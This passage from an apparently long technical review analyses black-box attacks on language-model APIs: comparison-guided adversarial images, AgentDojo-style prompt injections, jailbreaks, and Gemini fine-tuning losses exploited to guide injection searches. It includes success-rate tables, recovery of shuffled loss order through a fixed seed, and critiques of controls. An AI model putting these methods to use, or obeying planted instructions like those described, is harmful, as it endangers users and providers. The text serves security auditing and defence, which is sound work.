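| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21.0% | 96.5% | 68.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 47.4% | 82.5% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 26.3% | 45.6% | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 28.1% | 10.5% | 63.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 87.7% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
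| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | Not available | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | Not available | 35.1% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | Not available | 49.1% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | Not available | 31.6% | 64.9% |

The method made the largest difference on Claude Opus 4. Transfer alone succeeded on 18 images (31.6%), comparison alone on 15, and the two together on 37 (64.9%). Separately, the two succeeded on at most 33 different images, so at least four images required the combination. A transferred image that doesn't quite work seems to be a good place to start a search.

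On GPT-4o mini, comparisons added less than two points because transfer had already succeeded on 92.9% of the images. Zhang and colleagues think OpenAI's models may process images much as CLIP does. For such a model, restricting what the interface returns would barely affect an attacker who has a good stand-in model.

In the image test, attacks using log-probabilities succeeded much more often than those using comparisons on most models. On GPT-4o mini, log-probabilities raised the success rate from 50.8% to 87.7% without transfer. The exception is Llama 3.2 90B, where they did worse, which is odd because an attacker can already tell from accurate scores which of two images is better. The researchers built the log-probability attack themselves as a baseline, so a stronger version may be possible.

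### Comparisons for prompt injection and jailbreaks

The gap between numbers and text nearly disappeared for prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues adapted 56 cases from AgentDojo, a set of tests for assistants that use tools. For example, an assistant had to summarise a document while a planted instruction told it to send an email. The attack succeeded only if the model called the unwanted function. They also tested jailbreaks on the 50 harmful requests used by Andriushchenko and colleagues, with a limit of 200 queries.

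| Task | Model | Before search | With log-probabilities | With comparisons | Mean queries for comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Llama 3.1 70B | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% | Not listed separately |
| Prompt injection | GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% | Not listed separately |
| Prompt injection | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% | Not listed separately |
| Prompt injection | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6% | Not available | 55.4% | Not listed separately |
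| Prompt injection | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | Not available | 62.5% | Not listed separately |
| Jailbreak | Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Jailbreak | Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| Jailbreak | GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| Jailbreak | GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Jailbreak | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | Not available | 100% | 12.5 |
| Jailbreak | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | Not available | 40% | 79.3 |

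On both GPT-4o models, the two kinds of search differed by one injection case out of 56. (For Llama, the first two injection figures match fractions of 57 cases and the third a fraction of 56, so the sets of cases may have differed.) Across images, injections and jailbreaks, the attacks needed between 5 and 450 queries on average. One attack on Gemini through the fine-tuning interface took 90 jobs and at least 15 hours.

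I would be cautious about crediting all of this to the model's comparisons. Zhang and colleagues don't report a control that picks which version to keep by coin flip, so it is hard to separate the benefit of the comparisons from the benefit of trying many versions. Labunets and colleagues ran this kind of control for Gemini's training loss, using random scores.

The doubt is most serious for the quickest jailbreaks. GPT-4.1 mini complied with 28% of requests before any search. If each new version had an independent 28% chance of working, ten versions would succeed 96% of the time, close to the 98% in the table. This calculation overstates how often chance alone would succeed, because some requests are harder than others and real attempts are therefore not independent. But an average of five queries leaves little room for step-by-step improvement. The results for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama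 3.1 70B are more persuasive because both models refused all 50 requests before the search began.

The handwritten prompt also affects the jailbreak results. The attack succeeded on Claude Sonnet 3.5 every time when it started from that prompt. When it started from random tokens, the success rate fell to 78% and the average number of queries more than doubled. On Llama 3.1 70B, the attack succeeded every time from either starting point.

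On GPT-4.1 mini, comparisons did far better than log-probabilities. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the log-probability search pushes the model towards an agreeable first word, which may trigger its defences, while the comparison looks like a harmless question. A coin-flip control would test this explanation too, since random changes would not push the model towards that word either.

Some models don't produce usable comparisons. GPT-4o mini consistently refused to answer the comparison question for jailbreaks, although it answered for injections. The smallest Qwen model picked the first image even when the researchers swapped the order. Providers can see comparison queries in their logs, and in an injection attack each query contains two nearly identical copies of the planted instruction. These queries reveal more about the attack than a fine-tuning job that trains on harmless-looking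 answers.

The attacks also had different goals. An unwanted function call can be worded in many ways, and a jailbreak can succeed with any harmful answer. Hayase and colleagues used log-probabilities to make a language model produce one exact string, and Labunets and colleagues required the assistant to keep quiet about the injection. Zhang and colleagues did not set either requirement. Their results show that injected actions remain a serious risk even when a provider hides all numerical outputs. An attacker who needs one precise and stealthy answer may still gain more from a numerical loss.

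### Whether more capable models are easier to attack

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to their method because these models compare inputs better. The Qwen results fit this well, as comparisons alone fooled the 3B, 7B and 72B models on 5.3%, 21.0% and 47.4% of the images. But the results for the two Llama models differ by only one image out of 57, although one model has about eight times as many parameters as the other.

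Among the closed models, by contrast, larger or newer models usually resisted better. The attack succeeded on 45.6% of the images with Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, and on 26.3% with the larger and newer Claude Opus 4. The rate was lower still for Claude Sonnet 3.7, at 14.0%. GPT-5 mini resisted better than GPT-4o mini. In the jailbreak test, the attack worked every time on Claude Sonnet 3.5 but on only 40% of requests for its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, where it also needed about six times as many queries.

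The injection results are inconclusive. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was somewhat easier to attack than Haiku 3.5, while GPT-4o was harder to attack than GPT-4o mini. But the models weren't tested under equal conditions, because the researchers adjusted the injected instructions to the model and added defensive system prompts for Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o mini.

The log-probability results help explain the Qwen pattern. When the attacker could read the model's scores, the attack succeeded more often against the 3B model than the 72B model, at 93.0% against 82.5%. The 3B model had withstood the text-only attack only because it failed to answer the question on which that attack depended. Greater capability seems to make a model's answers more useful to the attacker, at least until the model can tell two similar inputs apart. Beyond that point, its resistance to the altered input and its tendency to answer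 rather than refuse probably matter more, and both depend on how the developer trained it. A provider therefore can't predict the risk from a model's size or general ability and has to run the comparison attack on each new model.

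## Testing whether a reported training loss describes the base model

A fine-tuning job changes the model whose losses it reports, and the provider may calculate those losses in an undocumented way. An attacker can use the losses only if they still describe the base model. Labunets and colleagues therefore tested Gemini's training losses before using them in an attack. They checked whether the job changed the model, how the loss related to log-probabilities, whether it could be used to identify better prompts, and whether an outsider could match each loss to its example. An auditor can run the same checks on any fine-tuning interface.

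### Does the job leave the model nearly unchanged?

After the first step, every loss comes from a model that has already trained on earlier examples. After *k* steps of one example each, the parameters are

$$\theta_k = \theta_0 - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the base model's parameters, $\alpha$ for the learning rate and $u_j$ for the direction and relative size of step *j*. If the steps are small, the loss on a new example is approximately

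$$L_{\theta_k}(y \mid x) \approx L_{\theta_0}(y \mid x) - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j \cdot \nabla L_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)$$

The last term is the error that training introduces. It shrinks with the learning rate, so if a customer chooses a very small rate, every reported loss is effectively the base model's.

At an ordinary learning rate, this error would distort a search because every example in the job has the same target answer. Each step trains the model to give that answer, so a prompt late in the job would get a lower loss than an equally good prompt near the start. If each step lowered the loss on all the other examples by 0.01, the drift after 500 steps would be 5, which could easily hide the difference between two prompts. With a learning rate 10,000 times smaller, the drift would be 0.0005.

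To test this on Gemini, the researchers submitted the same training set repeatedly and varied only the learning rate, across a wide range of very small values. The losses were identical down to the last reported digit. Computers store parameters with limited precision, so a small enough step can round to no change, which may be why the losses matched.

Identical losses could also occur if a service silently raises any learning rate below some minimum to that minimum. All the jobs would then train the model equally and report equal losses, even though the model was changing. This is unlikely for Gemini, because when a job contained the same example more than once, the repeats received the same loss, whereas real training between them should have changed it. Equal losses across jobs show only that the learning rate setting has no effect, so an auditor should also compare repeated examples within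 a job to check that the model isn't changing.

Testing matters even more where customers set a learning-rate multiplier instead of the learning rate itself, because they can't know the actual rate. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) reports finding no explanation of the multiplier in OpenAI's official documentation. The study also had to assume that OpenAI uses LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

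LoRA changes what counts as a small update. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small open Qwen model with and without LoRA at the same low learning rate and measured how far its parameters moved.

| Training steps | Distance with full fine-tuning | Distance with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000013 | 0.0000000043 |
| 16 | 0.00013 | 0.000000095 |
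| 256 | 0.0035 | 0.000014 |

The model moved about as far in 256 LoRA steps as in one step of full fine-tuning. The early losses in a fine-tuning job on a service that uses LoRA may therefore describe the base model quite well, even at a learning rate that looks normal. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because developers usually choose higher learning rates for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. How far the parameters move is also only a rough guide to how much a model's answers change.

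An auditor can compare the answers directly if the interface returns log-probabilities for both the base model and the tuned copy. Chauvin and colleagues sent two models the same one-letter prompt, requested a single token of output, and repeated this ten times. They averaged each token's log-probability for each model and took the mean absolute difference between the averages:

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)} \right|$$

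Here *n* is the number of distinct tokens in the results, and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the two averages for token *i*. A permutation test checked whether *S* was larger than chance would produce by shuffling the readings between the two models many times and recalculating *S* each time. The test could detect a single step of full fine-tuning, but LoRA changes were much harder to detect. A negative result after a tuning job would suggest that the job's losses came from a model very close to the base model.

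### Does the loss track log-probability?

Even if the model stays the same, the reported loss may not be the cross-entropy of the answer. Google's documentation did not explain how Gemini's loss was calculated. Some training methods count only the answer's tokens, while others also count the prompt's. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) examines weights for the prompt's tokens from 0, which ignores them, to 1, which counts them as much as the answer's. A provider may also use a custom loss, for instance to train one model to imitate another.

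The Gemini API did not return log-probabilities, so Labunets and colleagues used Vertex AI, Google's enterprise platform, which returned an average log-probability for each of up to eight responses. They assumed that both services ran the same base model.

The sign of this average can cause confusion. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* reference defines it as the average log-probability of the response's tokens, with higher values meaning more confidence. The fitted relation in *Fun-tuning* needs the opposite sign, so that the number is positive and falls as the answer becomes more likely. With *A* for this positive version, the relation is

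$$R(x, y) = K(x) + m \cdot A(y \mid x)$$

where *R* is the reported training loss, *m* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *K* is an unknown amount that depends on the input. Multiplying the average by the length gives the answer's cross-entropy, *L*(*y* | *x*). The reported loss is therefore the number an attacker wants plus an unknown amount. With Google Cloud's sign, the plus in the formula becomes a minus.

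The researchers found this relation by giving Gemini three prompts, including a request for a long essay on the benefits of exercise, and scoring longer and longer opening passages of each answer. For each prompt, the training loss and the total from Vertex AI rose together, with a nearly constant gap between them. The gap differed from prompt to prompt, so they made *K* depend on the input but not on the answer's length.

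*K* can apparently be large. In one published example, the prompt asked Gemini to repeat a three-word phrase, and the training loss for the correct answer was 16.08. If that were cross-entropy alone, the model would have given that answer a probability of about one in ten million. Most of the loss probably came from *K*.

They then tested the relation on ten open-ended questions. They cut Gemini's answers to the same length, collected the average log-probability and the training loss for each, and fitted a straight line to the ten pairs. R², the share of variation in one quantity that the line explains from the other, approached 1 as they allowed longer answers.

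The relation predicts this improvement. If *K* is unrelated to *A*, the expected fit at length *m* is

$$R^2 = \frac{m^2\,\mathrm{Var}(A)}{m^2\,\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(K)}$$

Suppose *K* has a standard deviation of 10 across the questions, and the average loss per token has a standard deviation of 0.2. With 10-token answers, R² is about 0.04. It rises to 0.80 with 100 tokens and to more than 0.99 with 1,000. Real answers would probably show a slower rise, because averages over more tokens tend to differ less between questions. (Labunets and colleagues print a different formula that counts all of *K* as error. A fitted line absorbs the average of *K*, so only its variation should count, but both formulas approach 1 as answers get longer.)

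An R² near 1 does not confirm the exact formula, because a loss that counted every answer token at half weight would fit a straight line just as well. The comparison of the three prompts is better evidence on this point, since half weighting would have made the gap change with length. Ten questions are also a small sample.

Both tests used answers that Gemini had written, since Vertex AI returned average log-probabilities only for generated responses. An attacker usually wants an answer that the model would almost never give before the attack. A fine-tuning interface will score such an answer because the customer uploads it as a training example, but the researchers had no log-probabilities to check those scores against. The same formula probably applies to unlikely answers, though a provider should test this on its own model, since it can compute the log-probability of any string there.

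### How the unknown term can mislead a search

A search keeps the target answer fixed and compares different prompts. For two candidates, the difference in reported loss is

$$R(x_1, y) - R(x_2, y) = \left[L(y \mid x_1) - L(y \mid x_2)\right] + \left[K(x_1) - K(x_2)\right]$$

The unknown term *K* cancels only if it is the same for both candidates. Suppose the first candidate has an answer loss of 6 and a *K* of 20, while the second has an answer loss of 5 and a *K* of 22. The reported losses are 26 and 27, so the search keeps the first candidate, although the second makes the target answer about 2.7 times as likely. Repeating the job does not correct the mistake, because each candidate's *K* stays the same.

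The good fit for long answers is little help here, because some prompt injections aim at an answer of a few tokens, such as a false number for a program's output, and for short answers *K* can outweigh the part that matters. But the regression compared ten unrelated questions, while the candidates in a search may differ by a single token, so *K* should vary less between candidates. An auditor therefore can't judge the risk from the regression alone.

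Labunets and colleagues could not determine how Gemini calculated *K*. They suggest that the loss may have covered the prompt as well as the answer, and possibly hidden tokens that Google adds to each example. If so, a search would favour prompts to which the model assigns high probability over the strings of random tokens that attacks often produce. Some of the fall in the reported loss would then come from the prompt becoming more probable, which may not help the attack.

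### Does the loss rank candidates usefully?

The researchers tested the ranking directly with three questions that have short, well-known answers: Scooby-Doo's breed, the first US president, and the name of the spy known as 007. They made ten versions of each question by adding a different random token to the end, and used only versions that Gemini still answered correctly. They then chose the version with the lowest training loss and looked up its rank by log-probability. They did this 100 times per question, with new random tokens each time.

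For all three questions, the chosen version was usually among the best few. If the training loss had been useless, that version would have landed on each of the ten ranks about equally often. It was not always the best, so the loss is a noisy guide for short answers.

This result also makes it less likely that *K* arose because the training loss counted every prompt token at full weight. Gemini answered every version correctly, so the answer was probably close to certain each time and its loss varied little. If the prompt had counted fully, the differences in how surprising the random tokens were would probably have been much larger than that variation. The ranking would then have looked almost random, unless the more surprising tokens also made the answer less likely. Gemini's loss may have given the prompt a low weight, or *K* may have come mostly from something that all ten versions shared.

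The reference ranking may also have contained errors. Chauvin and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's log-probabilities varied between identical requests over two weeks. They explain that processing a request alongside other customers' requests, or on different hardware, can slightly change the result. If Vertex AI's averages varied in the same way, some of the apparent ranking mistakes came from the log-probabilities instead of the training loss. Gemini's training losses were identical from one job to the next, so they may be more repeatable than log-probabilities. An auditor who repeats the test should average several log-probability readings for each version.

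A search can make progress even if the reported loss ranks candidates imperfectly. If the reported and true losses follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, choosing the candidate with the lowest reported loss gives, on average, a fraction $\rho$ of the improvement that a perfect ranking would give. Among ten candidates, the lowest true loss is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so with a correlation of 0.5, the chosen candidate's true loss is on average 0.77 standard deviations below it. A search repeats this choice many times, so these smaller improvements can still add up.

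The test was easier than a real search in one way, because the model was already giving the target answer, while a successful injection has to move the model from its normal answer to a false one. The test also changed only one position, at the very end of the prompt, and compared ten candidates at a time, far fewer than the attack did. With more candidates, the lowest reported loss is more likely to come from a candidate with an unusually low *K*. Only the attack's success rates can show whether the signal is good enough for a real search.

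### Can a loss be matched to its example?

Gemini's fine-tuning interface did not return losses in the order of the uploaded examples. An attacker could therefore see that one candidate did well, but not which one. Submitting each candidate in a separate job would avoid the problem, but starting a job could take several minutes, so a large search would be very slow.

The protection was weak because the service used the same shuffled order for every job with the same number of examples, even when the examples differed. Labunets and colleagues concluded that it always started its random number generator from the same seed, the value that determines the generator's output. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty of matching losses to "random data shuffling", but an attacker who worked out the order once could use it in every later job of the same size.

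The researchers used a quick method to recover the approximate order from a single job. They measured its error against a slower method that is provably correct as long as no two different examples have the same loss. The quick method got 7–8% of positions wrong in jobs of the size used in the attack, and 3.6% in jobs with only 100 examples.

At that error rate, the lowest loss would be matched to the wrong candidate in about one of every 14 jobs, if mistakes are equally likely at every position. The search would then keep a roughly random candidate and have to recover the lost progress later. Labunets and colleagues considered this tolerable because the ranking was already noisy. Matching losses to candidates also depended on a batch size of one.

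A fixed seed helps developers repeat a training job and get the same result, and some services let the customer choose it. For example, *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* includes a seed in its OpenAI settings. If the seed also controls the order of the training examples, the customer can keep that order the same across jobs. An auditor should therefore check whether the order is predictable, as well as whether the service shuffles the data.

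### Did the two Google services run the same model?

The comparisons with log-probabilities all relied on the assumption that the Gemini API and Vertex AI served the same base model, which Labunets and colleagues did not test. Services that offer a model under the same name don't always run identical versions. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), earlier researchers found that a third of the Llama services they audited deviated from the reference weights. But Llama is an open model that many companies host, so the figure is a poor guide to how often two services from the same developer would differ.

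Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three involved open-weight models, and none involved the 19 OpenAI services. This suggests that closed models change less often without notice, although the researchers could not confirm any of the suspected changes with the providers. An auditor should still collect losses and log-probabilities close together in time.

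Their test for comparing two models would not have worked here, because it needs log-probabilities from both services. Other methods need only text. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) statistically compares two sets of sampled answers. *One Token Is Enough* uses single-token answers, such as the number a model gives when asked for a random one, because models differ in which answers they give most often. An auditor could apply either method to both services before comparing the services' numbers.

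A mismatch would probably have made Gemini's training loss look less informative than it was. Two quite different models would probably not produce a nearly constant gap as answers grew longer, or agree so often on the best of ten prompts. Small differences, such as those from storing the parameters less precisely, would mostly have added noise to the comparison. The close agreement is therefore some evidence that the services ran the same model or very similar ones.

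One of the two main targets in *Fun-tuning* was a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash that Google offered for tuning under a separate name. It may have differed from the version other people used. A provider can check whether two versions differ by comparing their parameters, but an outside auditor has to compare their answers.

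## How much the training loss adds to an attack

The loss-guided attack of Labunets and colleagues succeeded in 82.0% of test cases on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 65.3% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The training loss accounts for only part of that success. Many of the planted instructions worked as written, and more worked after a search that used random numbers instead of losses. Using the real losses raised the success rate by about 21 percentage points over that search on each model.

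### Forty planted instructions

Meta's PurpleLlama set contains 56 prompt injections that security researchers wrote by hand. Labunets and colleagues left out those that disguise the instruction in an unusual encoding, because Gemini didn't follow them, and drew 40 indirect injections at random from the rest. The 40 include commands to ignore earlier instructions, claims to switch the model into a special mode, attempts at persuasion, and hypothetical stories. Leaving out the encoded injections probably raised all the success rates somewhat.

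For each case, the search ran for 45 rounds, and in each round it kept the version of the planted text with the lowest loss.

The researchers then gave the new version to Gemini 20 times along with the user's question. GPT-4o judged each answer by the stricter standard, under which an answer fails if it mentions a trick or an override. The version's score was the share of answers that passed. A case's final score was the highest score from any round, and the attack success rate is the average of the final scores over the 40 cases.

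The attacker uses the loss to steer the search from round to round, and Gemini's answers to choose which of the 45 versions to keep at the end. Anyone who can query the model can get these answers. To find out what the loss adds, the researchers ran a control that replaced the losses with random numbers and changed nothing else. The control in effect tries 45 arbitrary versions and keeps the one that produces the best answers.

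| Model | Instruction as written | Search with random scores | Search with real losses | Added by real losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% | 20.7 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% | 21.5 points |

(In one list of key results, Labunets and colleagues give 63.5% for Flash. Their results table and a later passage have 65.3%, so the other figure is probably a slip that swapped two digits. If it were right, the real losses would have added 19.7 points.)

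The random search gained 18.8 points over the original instructions on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 16.3 points on Flash, so slightly more than half of the total improvement came from the losses. With 40 cases, 21 points is eight or nine more successes.

The control's own gain, which the researchers call "surprisingly large", has several possible causes that the experiment doesn't separate. In 15 of the 40 cases, they found the original instruction ambiguous, so both searches started with a short plain-English phrase added to tell the model to follow it. The unmodified instructions didn't have this phrase, so some of the control's gain may come from it. The random tokens may also help by setting the instruction apart from the surrounding text, and choosing the best of 45 versions helps too.

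On Gemini 1.0 Pro, the loss-guided search made most of its gains in the first 10 to 20 rounds, while the random search's success rate hardly changed from round to round. On Flash, the loss-guided search kept improving until about round 35, and the random search improved more slowly. We would expect this pattern if the losses were steering the search towards better text.

Success also depended on the task in the planted instruction. Instructions that sent the user to a phishing site to reset a password worked in only about 20% of cases on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 10% on Flash, even with real losses. Instructions to give false answers about a program's output worked in 80% of cases on Gemini 1.0 Pro but 40% on Flash. Every other type of task exceeded 60% on both models. Labunets and colleagues suggest that Google trained Gemini to resist phishing and that Flash is better at analysing code. Each percentage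 is based on only some of the 40 cases, so one or two different outcomes could change it noticeably.

### How reliable is the 21-point difference?

The researchers report a standard deviation of about four points for each search's success rate, calculated by scoring the same attack texts repeatedly. This measures how much the randomness in Gemini's answers affects the result, but not how much the result would change with 40 other injections, or if the search ran again with different random tokens. The difference of 21 points is therefore less decisive than the standard deviation makes it look.

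The choice of cases matters more. If each case either works or fails, a success rate of 82% in 40 cases has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, and a rate of 65% has a margin of about 15. Cases that work only some of the time make the margins smaller. The estimated difference between the searches may be more precise because both ran on the same cases, but the published averages don't show how often their results differed. If real losses did better than random scores in eight cases and worse in none, a split that lopsided would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the losses were useless. If they did better in 12 cases and worse in four, that figure would be about 8%. The similar gain on a second model is reassuring, though that test used the same 40 cases.

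Keeping the best round inflates the scores as well. If a planted text works 30% of the time and the search never improves it, the best of 45 rounds of 20 answers each would still show a success rate of about 53% by luck. This raises the scores of both searches but not those of the unmodified instructions, which have only one version each to score. Luck could explain part of the control's gain, but it should matter less for the difference between the two searches.

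Labunets and colleagues tested the texts they had computed on one release of Gemini 1.0 Pro on two other releases at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly the service picks tokens, and at 0 the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a text rarely gets a high score by luck. The original instructions succeeded in 42.5% of cases, the control's texts in about 62%, and the loss-guided texts in about 88%. Both gains remained, so neither came mainly from lucky scoring. The researchers give no comparable figures for texts both computed and tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

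GPT-4o may also have misjudged some answers. The researchers illustrate their stricter questions with two example answers but don't report how often GPT-4o agreed with human readers. A search that keeps the highest-scoring version will sometimes keep one only because GPT-4o scored it too high. Since this can happen in the control too, it casts more doubt on the overall success rates than on the difference between the searches.

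### Transfer to other Gemini models

The training loss adds much less to an attack when the attacker computes a text on one model and uses it on another. The researchers tested this with both sets of texts, scoring each text on five answers instead of 20.

| Computed on | Tested on | Instruction as written | Random scores | Real losses | Added by real losses | Added at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
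| 1.0 Pro | 1.0 Pro, latest release | 45.0% | 67.0% | 88.0% | 21.0 points | 26.5 points |
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Flash | 29.5% | 45.0% | 56.0% | 11.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Pro | 33.5% | 53.0% | 63.5% | 10.5 points | 6.0 points |
| 1.0 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 45.5% | 82.5% | 86.5% | 4.0 points | 0.0 points |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.0 Pro | 39.5% | 71.5% | 72.0% | 0.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 31.5% | 55.5% | 60.5% | 5.0 points | 4.5 points |
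| 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 48.0% | 85.5% | 89.0% | 3.5 points | 4.5 points |

Labunets and colleagues say that their attacks transfer well, and the success rates are high, but the texts from the random search transfer almost as well. Using the real losses keeps its full advantage when attacks move between releases of the same model, but adds at most 11 points when they move between different models. The loss seems to lead the search towards tokens that suit one particular model, while the part that works on other models is mostly the instruction itself, with almost any tokens around it.

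The results are most extreme on Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the random search's texts succeeded in 82.5% to 90.0% of cases, depending on the source model and the temperature, and real losses added 0 to 4.5 points. One reason for the small gain is that a success rate of 85% leaves little room for improvement. But real losses also eliminated a smaller share of the random search's failures on Gemini 2.0 Flash (0 to 32%) than on the two models where the researchers ran the search directly (53% and 38%).

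The researchers suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash may be better at following instructions, including planted ones. If so, an attacker has less need for the training loss because simple methods already work. They did not run the search directly on Gemini 2.0 Flash, so its own training loss might have added more than the losses from older models did.

Some of the transfer figures at the default temperature may be too high. Random texts made for Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded in 71.5% of cases on Gemini 1.0 Pro, while random texts made for Gemini 1.0 Pro itself succeeded in only 61.3%, which is hard to explain. At temperature 0, the Flash texts succeeded in 63.5% of cases, much closer to the expected result. The researchers may have picked the best round again for each target model. If so, luck would have raised the scores considerably, because there were only five answers per version. The last column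 of the table is probably more reliable.

These results suggest that a provider that reports losses for an older model puts a newer one at little extra risk. An attacker who can tune Gemini 3.8 Flash but wants to attack a Gemini 4 model might gain only a few points over random substitution. However, the tests covered only four models, all now old, and newer models may resemble each other more closely.

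### Ninety jobs or 90,000 losses

The control needed no fine-tuning jobs and took about 15 minutes per case. A loss-guided search needed 90 jobs per case, two per round, which took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Flash. Running all 40 cases one after another with real losses would take 25 days on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 100 days on Flash, although cases can run in parallel.

The experiment gave both searches the same number of rounds but not the same amount of time. An attacker could instead spend those 15 hours on 60 random searches. That probably wouldn't close the gap on Gemini 1.0 Pro, because the random search gained so little from additional rounds there. A longer random search might close some of the gap on Flash, where additional rounds did help.

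The attack by Labunets and colleagues used 90 training jobs per case. Each job contained 1,000 candidate texts, and the service returned a loss for every one, so a single case used 90,000 losses and the 40 cases used 3.6 million on each model. The search also needed about 900 ordinary answers per case for scoring. The paper counts each job as one query and contrasts its 90 queries per case with Google's test of Gemini 1.5, which used 15 million queries and reached success rates of 0 to 9%. Counted by losses, the attack used about a quarter of Google's total on each model. Counting jobs is reasonable for estimating delays or setting a limit on jobs, but it greatly understates how much information the attacker received.

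The attack might have worked with fewer loss values. In a simulation on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, success rates were already good with 125 candidates per round and didn't improve noticeably beyond 1,000. The simulation used exact losses and a slightly simpler search, so an attack with noisier losses might need more candidates.

Google's task was also harder, because it wanted one universal text instead of a separate text for each case. This is difficult because, in the tests described in Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* (January 2025), the attacker's email has to make an assistant send him private information, such as a passport number, from an earlier conversation whose contents he doesn't know.

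But Google later did much better with the same kind of goal, so this difficulty doesn't explain the low success rates. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, gives results for three automated attacks on 500 conversations that Google had not used to develop the attack texts. In the first, an attacking model writes persuasive emails and revises them according to their probability of success. The second adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps them if that probability rises. The third is a version of TAP, which doesn't use probabilities.

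| Model | Persuasive text, guided by probability | Random tokens, guided by probability | TAP, guided by answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96.2% | 84.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 52.0% | 75.4% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.0% | 67.2% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.8% | 4.2% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.2% | 99.4% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.4% | 63.8% | 30.8% |

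(The figures for the two Gemini 1.5 models follow from the differences that Google gives between them and the newer models. All the figures are for the best text that each attack produced.)

On Gemini 1.5 Flash, a single text succeeded in 82% to 96% of the conversations, depending on the attack. The 0 to 9% success rates in the earlier test were therefore probably due more to a weak search than to a resistant model, although Google may have tested different versions of Gemini 1.5 under different conditions. Labunets and colleagues were right that optimised injections remained a risk. However, their own control is much better evidence for the value of the training loss than the gap between their success rates and Google's early ones, which is poor evidence because other searches succeeded without the loss.

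### Evidence from newer models

Google's random-token attack resembles the attack through the fine-tuning interface, except that Google could read the probability of success directly. Labunets and colleagues think an outsider could run the two probability-guided attacks by using the training loss in place of that probability. Google's results may therefore show roughly what an attacker could achieve on newer models if the loss were an accurate guide.

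The random-token attack succeeded in only 4.2% of conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but still succeeded in 63.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Gemini 2.5* attributes the improvement over older models to adversarial training, which means training the model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which it cites for details, describes a set of adaptive attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

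These tests can't show how much a numerical score adds on the newer models, because Google reports no version of the attacks with random scores. TAP did better than both probability-guided attacks on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash but worse than both on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks also produce different kinds of text, so the scores are only one possible reason for these differences.

A brief literature search found no independent replication of the Gemini fine-tuning attack and no test of it on a model released since Gemini 2.0 Flash. The original experiment covered only one provider's service. Reviewers for the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy noted this limitation when they accepted the paper, and Labunets and colleagues agreed and called for studies of other services. The team had begun testing the attack on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, but OpenAI introduced a minimum learning-rate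 multiplier during those tests, around January 2025, and the team published no success rates.

The search found no published work that tests whether the training loss of a current closed model would still add 21 points, or closer to the four points on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Li and colleagues' later survey of fine-tuning security (2026) includes experiments, but its main results concern weight editing, hidden triggers and the loss of safety training. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection in long documents, includes two kinds of optimised attack and describes such attacks as typically relying on gradients and white-box access.

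## Estimating how many queries each disclosed signal saves

A provider deciding whether to keep reporting a number needs to know how many queries that number saves an attacker. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) proposes calculating this from the amount of information in each response. In its experiments, attacks needed roughly a thousand queries with the model's answers alone, a hundred with token scores as well, and a few dozen with the model's visible reasoning. These figures help compare signals, but the formula behind them doesn't give a minimum that providers can safely rely on, and the experiments didn't cover training losses.

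### Leakage in bits

Write *T* for what the attacker wants to find out and *Z* for everything the service returns in response to one query. The mutual information between them is

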